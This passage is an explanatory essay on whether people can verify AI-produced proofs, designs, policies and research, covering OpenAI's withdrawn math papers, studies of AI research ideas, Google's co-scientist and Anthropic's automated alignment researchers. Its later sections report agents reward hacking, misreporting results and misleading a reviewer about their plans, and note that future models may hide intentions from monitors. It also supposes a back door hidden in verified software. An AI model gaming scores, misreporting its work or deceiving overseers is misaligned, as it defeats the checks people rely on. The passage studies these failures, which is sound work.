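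The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated the central argument of one, and the other two relied on a construction from it, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, claims and assumptions. The company says it found the problems in an internal audit, and a representative said it had published about half of its results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that were verified in Lean.

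Most of the main results still had no formal proof at the end of November; Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the formalised share at about 42%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised in the first days are a poor guide to the true error rate, because nobody has carefully checked the whole collection.

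Progress is slow partly because experts have to decide what deserves their time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

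For the formalised results, Christiano's rule holds even if the AI is a better mathematician than its checkers, provided that people have read the statements correctly. The AI wrote the other results in hours, and specialists hadn't finished checking them almost two months later. Lean also replaces only some of the work mathematicians do on a proof. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by discussing its proof, simplifying it and using it elsewhere, and that formal proofs about computer programs wouldn't receive this attention. People who intend to act on a theorem need the understanding that comes from this attention to know where the theorem applies.

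### A proof about a system

A plan to prevent catastrophe could include software with a proof attached. For example, an AI could write a program for companies that sell synthetic DNA and prove that it blocks every order containing a sequence on an official list. Success is precisely defined, and the kernel can easily check the proof. The proof covers every possible order, which ordinary testing can't. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo show a program with a section that runs only if a scrambled version of the input equals 10. Testers might never find such an input, so an AI could hide a back door there. But if the back door let even one listed sequence through, the theorem would be false, and no valid proof of it could exist.

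The slides also state that "You can only verify what you have specified." For example, a customer could split a dangerous sequence between two orders so that neither contains it, and the program would correctly approve both. Biologists would have a good chance of noticing this gap, because the specification is short and they understand how people order DNA. Christiano's argument holds in this case, since people can judge the result without being able to write the program or follow the proof.

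Proof checking can't yet show that a superhuman AI is aligned, because nobody can yet write the theorem to be checked. The theorem would have to state, in terms of the numbers inside a neural network, that the system has the aims its developers intended. Yudkowsky notes elsewhere in his list that nobody has a general method for giving a system particular inner aims or verifying that it has them.

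### A physical device

People can test a device without understanding it. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century. They wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on physical laws they don't know. But they could feel the cold air if someone built the machine for them.

People checking an AI's plan couldn't test for side effects that they had no reason to suspect. Around 1930, chemists developed CFCs as a safer alternative to the toxic and flammable gases then used in refrigerators, and manufacturers later used them in air conditioners too. In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. The machines had worked for more than forty years by then, but testing whether they made cold air couldn't have revealed this danger.

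Suppose an AI designs an air filter for use in pandemics. People can test it on a harmless virus, check whether it harms animals or volunteers, and install it in one building before installing it in a thousand. They can also switch it off if something goes wrong. Christiano's argument works well for a device like this, although the tests could still miss harm that is slow or deliberately delayed.

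A machine that copies itself and spreads is much harder to test safely. Yudkowsky's examples involve microscopic machines of this kind, which people might be unable to recall after the first full-scale trial. Researchers could study the parts in a laboratory, but they would then have to predict how the machines would behave in the open. His argument is strong here, because settling the question would require releasing the machines, which is the step people wanted to check first.

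### An international policy

Suppose the AI writes a treaty that limits how many advanced chips a country may put in one data centre. People can check some of it before signing. Lawyers can look for contradictions, and governments can run an exercise in which one team hides a data centre and another tries to find it. But they have no precise statement of what success would be, and no easy test for it. Yudkowsky's argument about partly understood domains applies here, because people only partly understand how governments and companies would respond. A clever AI could also choose clauses for effects on the negotiators that no human foresees.

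His assumption that people lack some necessary knowledge fits policy less well. People might understand every clause of the treaty and be able to adopt it today, and the AI's only contribution might be having thought of it first. Governments already sign treaties written by people without knowing whether the treaties will work. If an AI wrote a treaty with the same text as a human one, it would have the same effects, but people would have more reason to worry that a superhuman author had chosen it for a flaw they couldn't see.

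Yudkowsky would probably deny that such a treaty was pivotal. He thinks an agreement among powerful developers only delays the danger unless progress in computer hardware and software stops worldwide. Christiano thinks conventional policy is more promising than this. He also warns that a company powerful enough to impose limits on chips by itself could impose a new world order, and that governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence.

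Their policy disagreement is therefore partly about whether a single act has to be enough. Governments could begin with a two-year agreement and renew it only if the inspections worked. They could then judge the agreement by its results instead of a forecast, but only if they could safely wait two years.

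## Research ideas from language models, judged before and after testing

Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about plans from AI systems that didn't exist yet. Language models already write research proposals, and three researchers at Stanford University have measured how well experts judge them. Experts scored proposals without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, and other researchers then carried out some of the proposals. The experts' scores predicted the results poorly, and the experts overrated the AI's proposals more than the human ones.

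### Scores on paper

For the first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, to write one idea each. The writers had ten days and received $300 each, with a $1,000 bonus for the five ideas that scored best. Every idea had to propose a new prompting technique, a way of wording or sequencing requests to a language model, on one of seven topics such as safety, mathematics or factual accuracy. Si and colleagues chose prompting because researchers could test the ideas quickly and cheaply.

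The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, in four steps:

1. The model searched for up to 120 papers on a topic and ranked them by relevance and interest.
2. It wrote 4,000 short ideas on the topic, working from a random ten of the best papers and the titles of its earlier ideas.
3. A program removed near-duplicates.
4. The model compared the remaining proposals in pairs over five rounds, and the proposals with the most wins went forward.

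Si and colleagues had tested the ranking step on papers submitted to an AI conference. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the model picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. Si also chose 49 proposals by hand from the set the model had ranked, and only 17 of them were in the model's top 49.

All the proposals followed one template, and a language model rewrote them in a uniform style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI's proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. Seventy-nine researchers, 24 of whom had also written ideas, then wrote 298 reviews. Each proposal received two to four reviews, and nobody reviewed their own.

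On a scale of 1 to 10, the human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty, the model's top choices 5.64 and Si's choices 5.81. The AI's lead in novelty was statistically significant whether the analysis treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The model's choices scored slightly lower than the human ideas for feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but chance could explain the difference. Overall scores were close, at 4.85 for the model's choices and 4.68 for the human ideas.

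The study compared the AI's ideas with typical human ideas, not the best ones. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10), so a proposal that was hard to carry out could still score well. Reviewers complained that some AI ideas left out important details, used unsuitable datasets or made unrealistic assumptions. They also often disagreed about the same idea.

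### Scores after testing

The second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), examined what happened when people carried the ideas out. Forty-three researchers each completed a project, 24 with an AI idea and 19 with a human one. They chose their preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics, without learning where it came from. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the method.

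The participants had three months and spent 103 hours on average, for $20 an hour and a $600 bonus. Each submitted the code and a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then wrote 181 reviews. The average scores for the 43 ideas changed as follows:

| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
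| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before testing, the AI ideas had a statistically significant lead over the human ideas on all four measures, but afterwards they trailed on all four. Their scores fell significantly further than those of the human ideas on every measure. For effectiveness, the AI ideas fell by 1.88 points and the human ideas by 0.05.

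The study gives good evidence that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but only weak evidence that the human ideas ended up better. The human ideas' lead is significant for excitement, effectiveness and the overall score if each review counts separately, but none of their leads is significant if each idea counts once.

Poor execution probably doesn't explain the drop. Reviewers rated the two groups of projects almost equally faithful to the original ideas, and gave their code the same average score. The people testing AI ideas did spend about 19 fewer hours on them, although they said they knew their topics slightly better. Some of the AI ideas included plans for ambitious studies with native speakers or cultural experts, which had impressed the first reviewers. In six cases, the participants replaced such a study with automatic scoring to save time and money. When Si and colleagues removed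 those six projects, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores.

The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. When they had only the proposal, many reviewers assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting that would be. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that this was hard to predict. Once they had the results, reviewers could see whether the method worked. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

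An idea's score before testing was mostly a weak predictor of its score afterwards. For excitement, the correlation among AI ideas was moderately negative, so the ideas that most excited reviewers before testing tended to excite them less afterwards. A funder who relied on the first scores would have favoured the AI ideas and gained nothing. Bad proposals do more damage when they are persuasive, and these reviewers faced a mild version of that problem even though the AI had no reason to deceive them.

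About a hundred hours of work was enough to test a guess about a prompting technique. Nobody can test a plan for governing biotechnology worldwide that way, so people would have to rely on the kind of judgement that failed here. The study covered only 43 projects in one narrow field, so it is unknown how badly that judgement would fail for such a plan.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, and newer systems do much more of the research themselves. *Kosmos* (2025) describes one that analyses a dataset for up to 12 hours, reads an average of 1,500 papers per run and writes a report that cites code or a paper for every statement. Independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. If a conclusion depended on five statements and the errors were independent, all five would be accurate only about 32% of the time, though the citations let a checker trace each statement to its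 source.

Using AI reviewers to correct the human weakness for novelty may introduce a different bias. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier research which found that reviews written by language models focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty.

### Why more ideas may not help

An AI whose ideas are mostly mediocre could still be useful if it generated enough of them to include a good one and someone recognised it. Si and colleagues designed their system to work this way, but only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated on each topic were distinct. The model repeated itself even though the researchers gave it the titles of its earlier ideas and instructed it to avoid them. Each new batch contained a smaller share of new ideas, and the number of distinct ideas eventually levelled off.

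Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand distinct ideas is excellent. A collection of 4,000 distinct ideas would have a 98% chance of containing at least one excellent one, while a collection of 200 would have an 18% chance. Asking the same model for another 4,000 ideas would barely help, because nearly all of them would be repeats.

Even 18% may be too high, because that figure is correct only if the model is as likely to write an excellent idea as any other. Language models learn from existing text, so they may rarely produce an idea that departs from what people usually write. If the chance of producing a particular excellent idea were one in a million per attempt, the chance of producing it in 4,000 independent attempts would be about 0.4%. Si and colleagues note that their study mostly measured the quality of typical ideas and may have missed rare ones that could transform a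 field.

Someone would also have to pick the excellent idea out of the 200. Si and colleagues tested whether AI judges could tell ideas that reviewers had placed in the top quarter from those in the bottom quarter. The best AI judge was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it could easily discard the excellent idea.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that different language models also give similar answers to open-ended questions, so using several models may not solve the repetition problem. In its best-known example, it claims that the models' answers to the request "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two groups.

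In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this. They labelled each answer by what it compared time to, and neither the labels nor several statistical methods supported the claim of two groups. They also object that *Artificial Hivemind* used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline for similarity. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe for soup. This baseline accounted for much of the reported similarity, but not all of it. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, but they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

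A similar doubt applies to the count of 200 distinct ideas. A program converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and counted it as a duplicate if its similarity to an earlier idea was above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Si and colleagues chose this cutoff after looking at pairs of ideas. All 4,000 ideas answered the same request, so some counted as duplicates may have differed in a detail that mattered. Still, the falling share of new ideas is good evidence that this model was running out of them. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose and test alignment methods, also tended to converge on similar ideas.

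### Google's AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, spends much of its computing power on criticising and revising ideas instead of only producing more. It consists of several language models with different jobs, as Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) explains. A scientist gives it a research question, and the system works through a cycle:

1. One model reads the literature and writes hypotheses.
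2. Another model looks for errors and checks whether the hypotheses are new.
3. A third compares hypotheses in pairs and gives each a rating, much like the ratings of chess players.
4. Another model combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses, which then go back for criticism and ranking.

The ratings come from AI judgements, so a high rating doesn't show that a hypothesis is true. Laboratory tests are better evidence. For one, scientists asked the system for existing drugs that might also treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Some of its suggestions already had laboratory evidence, and others were new for this disease. Several drugs inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish, which is a useful early result but doesn't show that they would help a patient.

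Gary Peltz, a liver researcher at Stanford, used small pieces of lab-grown human liver tissue to test drugs for fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term liver damage. He chose two of the drugs himself, and the co-scientist selected the other three. Neither of his choices worked, but two of the co-scientist's blocked fibrosis and helped liver cells regenerate, according to Google DeepMind (2026). One of them, the cancer drug vorinostat, blocked 91% of a damage response that can lead to scarring.

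This comparison is too small to show that the system chooses better than Peltz. A random split of the same five drugs would have put both successful ones among the system's three 30% of the time. Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* reports that Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics said all of the drugs were already well known to reduce fibrosis. Peltz answered that his own two choices had more published evidence behind them. He also said that Google had paid a small amount towards the tests.

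The co-scientist's most celebrated hypothesis concerns how genes spread between bacteria. Some bacteria carry pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which can build their own protective shells but need the tail of a virus to enter another cell. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know why the same cf-PICIs turn up in many species. After years of work, they found that the shells leave the cell without tails and pick up tails from viruses that infect various bacteria. The tail determines which species the DNA can enter.

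The team hadn't yet published this result when Google asked them to try the system. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that this made a good test, because checking a new hypothesis from an AI can take decades and here the experiments were already finished. The system received the research question, the introduction to the unpublished paper and its list of references. Within days, it proposed the same explanation as the team. Penadés was so surprised that he wrote to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer.

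Google's AI co-scientist didn't need access to Penadés's computer, because part of the answer was already in print. According to a New Scientist passage that a reader copied into the comments on Slashdot's *Google's AI Co-Scientist Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days*, the team had published a paper in 2023 about cf-PICIs stealing virus tails, and the system had received this paper. The team then believed that cf-PICIs could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. The system may have reached the right answer because it overlooked this supposed limit. Penadés accepted that the pieces had all been published separately and said that the system had put them together. Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that the study was more of a showcase.

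The objection makes the achievement smaller but doesn't remove it. The team had known the published pieces longer than anyone, yet still needed years of experiments to find the answer. If scattered papers already contain the ideas needed for a better vaccine or air filter, a system like this might put them together.

The test provides less evidence about whether people could recognise such a hypothesis. Penadés knew at once that the answer was right because his team had already done the experiments. Without them, he would have had a plausible hypothesis that conflicted with what he believed about virus tails, and he might have put it aside.

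### Agents that carry out their own ideas

Asking experts about a question they have already answered in private also works for whole research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this with two papers whose authors had submitted them to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made them public. One was about how a language model's personality traits are organised and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when data in a table no longer resemble a model's usual data.

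For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, a separate budget for experiments and full web access. It had to choose an approach, run the experiments and write a paper good enough for the conference. The original authors then graded the result. They had spent months on the question, so they were better placed than ordinary reviewers to notice what was missing.

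Both papers failed clearly, with the one on personality traits scoring 2 and the one on tables scoring 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The authors criticised the choice of data, the reasoning and the writing. In the paper on tables, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "proof by example".

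The failures didn't come from a lack of technical skill. Beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Instead, the agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computer setups and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical problem people had to solve was a bug in the software that ran the agents. People also gave the agents an extra day and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly.

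Here too, both authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The agent studying personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It spent the rest of its time on a paper reporting that nothing worked. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

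The system in the Si studies produced ideas that looked better before testing than after, whereas these agents may have discarded good ideas because they tested them badly. The second mistake is harder to notice, because the final paper contains only a weak idea and a report that the better ones failed. In work on existential risk, it could lead people to abandon a promising safeguard.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or invented results to make their papers look better. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time. The researchers repeated the project on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software. The model used a more realistic dataset, but again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

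The study covered only two questions, too few to show what AI agents can do in general. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own methods. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into runaway superintelligence, and they disclose this as a possible bias. They released the reviews and many of the records so that others can check their interpretation. They plan to repeat the study with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

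The agents could also consult AI reviewers while they worked. One reviewer, which saw only the paper, rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that human experts later made. But it listed the serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Since both papers deserved rejection, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether this reviewer recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper.

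## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to write papers that satisfied experts, and both papers failed. Anthropic gave its automated alignment researchers the clearer goal of raising a score. In two studies from April and August 2026, teams of these Claude agents tested ideas by training models and used the scores to decide what to try next. They outscored human researchers in both studies, although the humans had far fewer chances to test their ideas.

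### A weak teacher and a strong student

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them while sometimes misjudging their work. Researchers can study a small version of this problem with two AI models. A weak model labels a set of examples, with some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Researchers hope the strong model will draw on what it already knows and outperform the weak one.

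Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR). EleutherAI, a research group that has worked on the same problem, gives the formula as

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher).

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels. Suppose the weak teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%. If the student scores 75%, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.75. A student that copied its teacher exactly would have a PGR of 0, and one that did worse would have a negative PGR.

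In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher model with 0.5 billion parameters and a student model with 4 billion, both tiny by current standards. The models judged which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then continued the work. Each had its own workspace, the researchers' code and access to a shared forum. An agent would choose a method, run experiments and send its predictions to a server that held the correct answers. The server returned a PGR, and the agent posted its findings for the others. After five more days and a total of 800 hours of work by the agents, their best method reached 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

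Some of the methods were simple. One, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, and then on all of them. Another reached 0.75 by keeping only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the strong model's internal representation of the text. Wen and colleagues called this method alien but could still understand it. They spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them, as Christiano's rule about research predicts. They expect later agents to produce methods that are hard to check if people reward only the score.

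The comparison with the two researchers was uneven. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, while the agents put in 800. An online post, *takes on automating alignment*, argues that people could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. This is untested but may well be true. However, an agent-hour cost about $22, so a laboratory could afford many more experiments with agents than with people.

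The figure of 0.97 also overstates how well the best method works. The agents could submit predictions to the test as often as they liked, and their best method was the one that scored highest on that same test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this. Results on tasks that the agents hadn't worked on are a better measure of the methods.

### Trying the methods elsewhere

Wen and colleagues applied two of the best methods to two new tasks, judging whether mathematical answers were right and whether computer programs worked. They adjusted the settings but did not change the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the top method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still double the human-tuned methods' score on code. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the guesses the strong model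 made before training, which were much poorer for code.

The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, using Anthropic's own training systems. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method had failed in production, and Anthropic's summary also calls the tested method the most effective one. But the full report identifies it as a method that had scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method was apparently never tried in production.

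Wen and colleagues suspect that they were partly to blame for the failure. The method depends on how strongly the untrained model prefers one answer to another, and they measured this only by asking for a single letter, A or B. The preferences they measured were too weak to correct many labels. A richer way of asking might work better, but they hadn't tried one. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them. A laboratory would therefore need to test such a method again on its newest system before relying on it there.

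### Ten alignment failures

In August, Anthropic's agents worked on faults that developers already try to remove from their models. For *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten of these faults, including deception, power seeking, revealing private information, sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of telling the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to help with a harmful request). A method that reliably made AI systems less deceptive or less inclined to seek power would be directly relevant to existential risk, though the open models in the main study had only two to seven billion parameters and posed no such risk themselves.

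For each failure, the agents worked through the same loop:

1. Four agents read the literature and write a shared survey of earlier methods.
2. Five other agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and a leaderboard of results so far. Each then picks a method to try.
3. The agent writes a short paper that explains the method before it has any results. AI monitors check that the code matches the paper and follows the rules, which forbid using test questions or copying the answers of a stronger model.
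4. The agent's program trains the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model. The agent posts the result and begins again, for up to 48 hours.

The automated researchers' best method for reducing sycophancy first nudges the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with flattery, so that the model gives franker answers. It then trains the model to give those answers without the nudge. This closed only 26% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Anthropic reports that the best methods for the ten failures closed between 26% and 96% of the gap.

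The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once for each failure. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. For each one, the evaluator worked out the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method had closed. It then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. Invented figures for three benchmarks show how this differs from an ordinary average:

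| Share of the gap closed | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 90%, 80%, 10% | 60% | 42% |
| 90%, 90%, 0% | 60% | 0% |

The overall score multiplies the improvements on each benchmark, so an agent that makes no improvement on one benchmark scores zero, however well it does on the others.

Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Some of the hidden benchmarks closely resembled the visible ones. For example, the agents trained against one set of text adventure games for power seeking, and the hidden benchmark used other games from the same collection.

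Petri, an open-source auditing tool, provided a more varied test. One AI invents a scenario and talks to the model, and a judge scores the model's worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. The agents' methods improved almost all of these scores, but sometimes by much less than the benchmarks suggested. On deception, the agents closed about 82% of the gap on the visible benchmarks, but the chosen method only lowered the audit score from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way to a perfect 1. A method from the middle of the leaderboard did just as well in the audit, so the later improvements in the agents' score may have made the model very little more honest. The audit score for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, improved much more, from 8.7 to 2.1.

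Anthropic's summary overstates the result when it says the methods worked without degrading the models' capabilities. The evaluator rejected a method only if a model became clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and there were so few test questions that a drop of up to about 11 points could pass. Instruction-following fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Chance might explain any one of these drops, but probably not all ten. Chen and colleagues say in an appendix that the check rules out a collapse in capabilities but doesn't show that they are unchanged.

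### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each participant had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI to search the literature and help with the writing, but the concept had to be their own. Chen's team then implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

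The 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

The people had no chance to improve their ideas after seeing a result. This was a serious handicap because an idea that missed a single benchmark scored zero, and its author never found out. An agent in the same position would have seen which benchmark was at fault and tried again. For three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. If a team tested 150 methods at an even pace over 48 hours, it had tested about 20 when it overtook the best human idea.

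The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scores, and chance had raised some of those scores. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by three points, the best would appear about eight points better than it really was. The hidden benchmarks don't have this problem, because the agents never saw those results and so couldn't choose a method that had scored well on them by chance.

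One of Anthropic's charts makes the agents' advantage over human researchers look larger than it was. For deception, it shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and the humans closing 20%, but the 20% is the average of the human proposals. Anthropic writes in the accompanying text that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, which would put the best human method at roughly 60 to 70%. Both methods were based on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

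Chen and colleagues see the contest as evidence for dividing the work rather than as a direct comparison. People would choose the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find. The cost supports this division, since an agent used about $4 of model time an hour while the human researchers received $150. A contest in which people could also run twenty experiments would be stronger evidence of whether people or agents have better ideas.

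### Many agents, few ideas

Agents that can read one another's results tend to end up doing the same thing. In April, each of the nine agents began with a different and deliberately vague suggestion, such as giving some training examples more weight than others. A second team of nine received no suggestions and quickly settled on a few approaches. Its best PGR was almost three times the human figure of 0.23 but far below the first team's 0.97. Wen and colleagues ran only one team of each kind, so part of the difference may be luck.

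The agents performed worse with more detailed guidance. They did less well when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing than when they could organise the work themselves. The researchers also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many sounded principled but didn't work, much like the AI proposals that impressed reviewers in Si's studies. Agents given only a vague direction could drop an idea after a small early test.

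In August, the agents converged even more strongly. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique based on a published one. For power seeking, 95% taught the model to prefer one of two answers to the other. But for two of the failures, the agents changed their main approach when another began to score better.

This time, the 30 runs that Chen and colleagues started from a human idea reached similar scores to the 30 in which agents chose their own direction. For jailbreaks, the researchers also gave the five agents on a team five different human ideas. The search was more varied at first, but the variety was gone after about 20 methods. Human ideas may still have helped every team, because all of them had read the same survey of published human research. The survey may also explain why the April result didn't recur, since it gave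 all the August agents the same good starting point.

Convergence is a problem only if the agents miss a better approach, and they can't know whether they have. In an extra experiment, Chen and colleagues accepted a method only if an AI judge found it sufficiently surprising. For power seeking, the resulting method was far safer in the audit than the one from the ordinary search. For sycophancy, it was worse, and hardly better than no training. So the agents had missed a better method in one case out of two, though their scores gave them no reason to look for it. A thousand agents that agreed on a way to prevent a catastrophe could likewise have missed a better one.

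### How the agents cheated

In both studies, the agents engaged in reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what it was meant to measure. In April, some agents noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so they ignored the teacher. On the coding task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Others used the server's replies to work out some of the correct answers, or trained the same model many times and kept the version that happened to score highest.

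The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found another. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated, but a person first had to recognise each trick as cheating. The coding trick, for example, counted as cheating only because the experiment was about learning from a weak teacher, since running a program is otherwise a sensible way to find out whether it works.

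The August experiment was harder to cheat in, because the agents handed over a trained model instead of a list of predictions and never saw the test questions. Afterwards, an AI monitor checked the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and flagged 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted the same thing, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it had made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about its plan. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods the study reports.

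The true number could be higher, because 39 includes only the cases the monitor caught. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the suspected cases, and the agents it judged were also Opus 4.8. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor found most of the cheating, because this model still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning, but it adds that future models may not. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low figure doesn't show what would happen with agents that were.

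### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In the main August experiment, a strong model worked on much weaker ones. Developers who hope that each generation of AI will help align the next need a weaker model to work on a stronger one, so Chen and colleagues also tried that. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The early Opus was only slightly stronger, scoring 158 to Sonnet 5's 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

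Sonnet 5 could write training data but couldn't change the training method. It had to improve on all ten failures together, and the researchers rejected any attempt that made one of them significantly worse. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

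Getting so close with so few examples is impressive, but Sonnet 5 selected its data by running the Petri audit repeatedly, so its 65% is a result on the same test it used to choose the data. The two figures therefore don't mean that it did nine-tenths of Anthropic's work. The audit also covers only ten kinds of failure. In another version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen and colleagues add that the finding doesn't directly apply to the model's overall alignment. They also hadn't tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally go through.

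### What people have to get right

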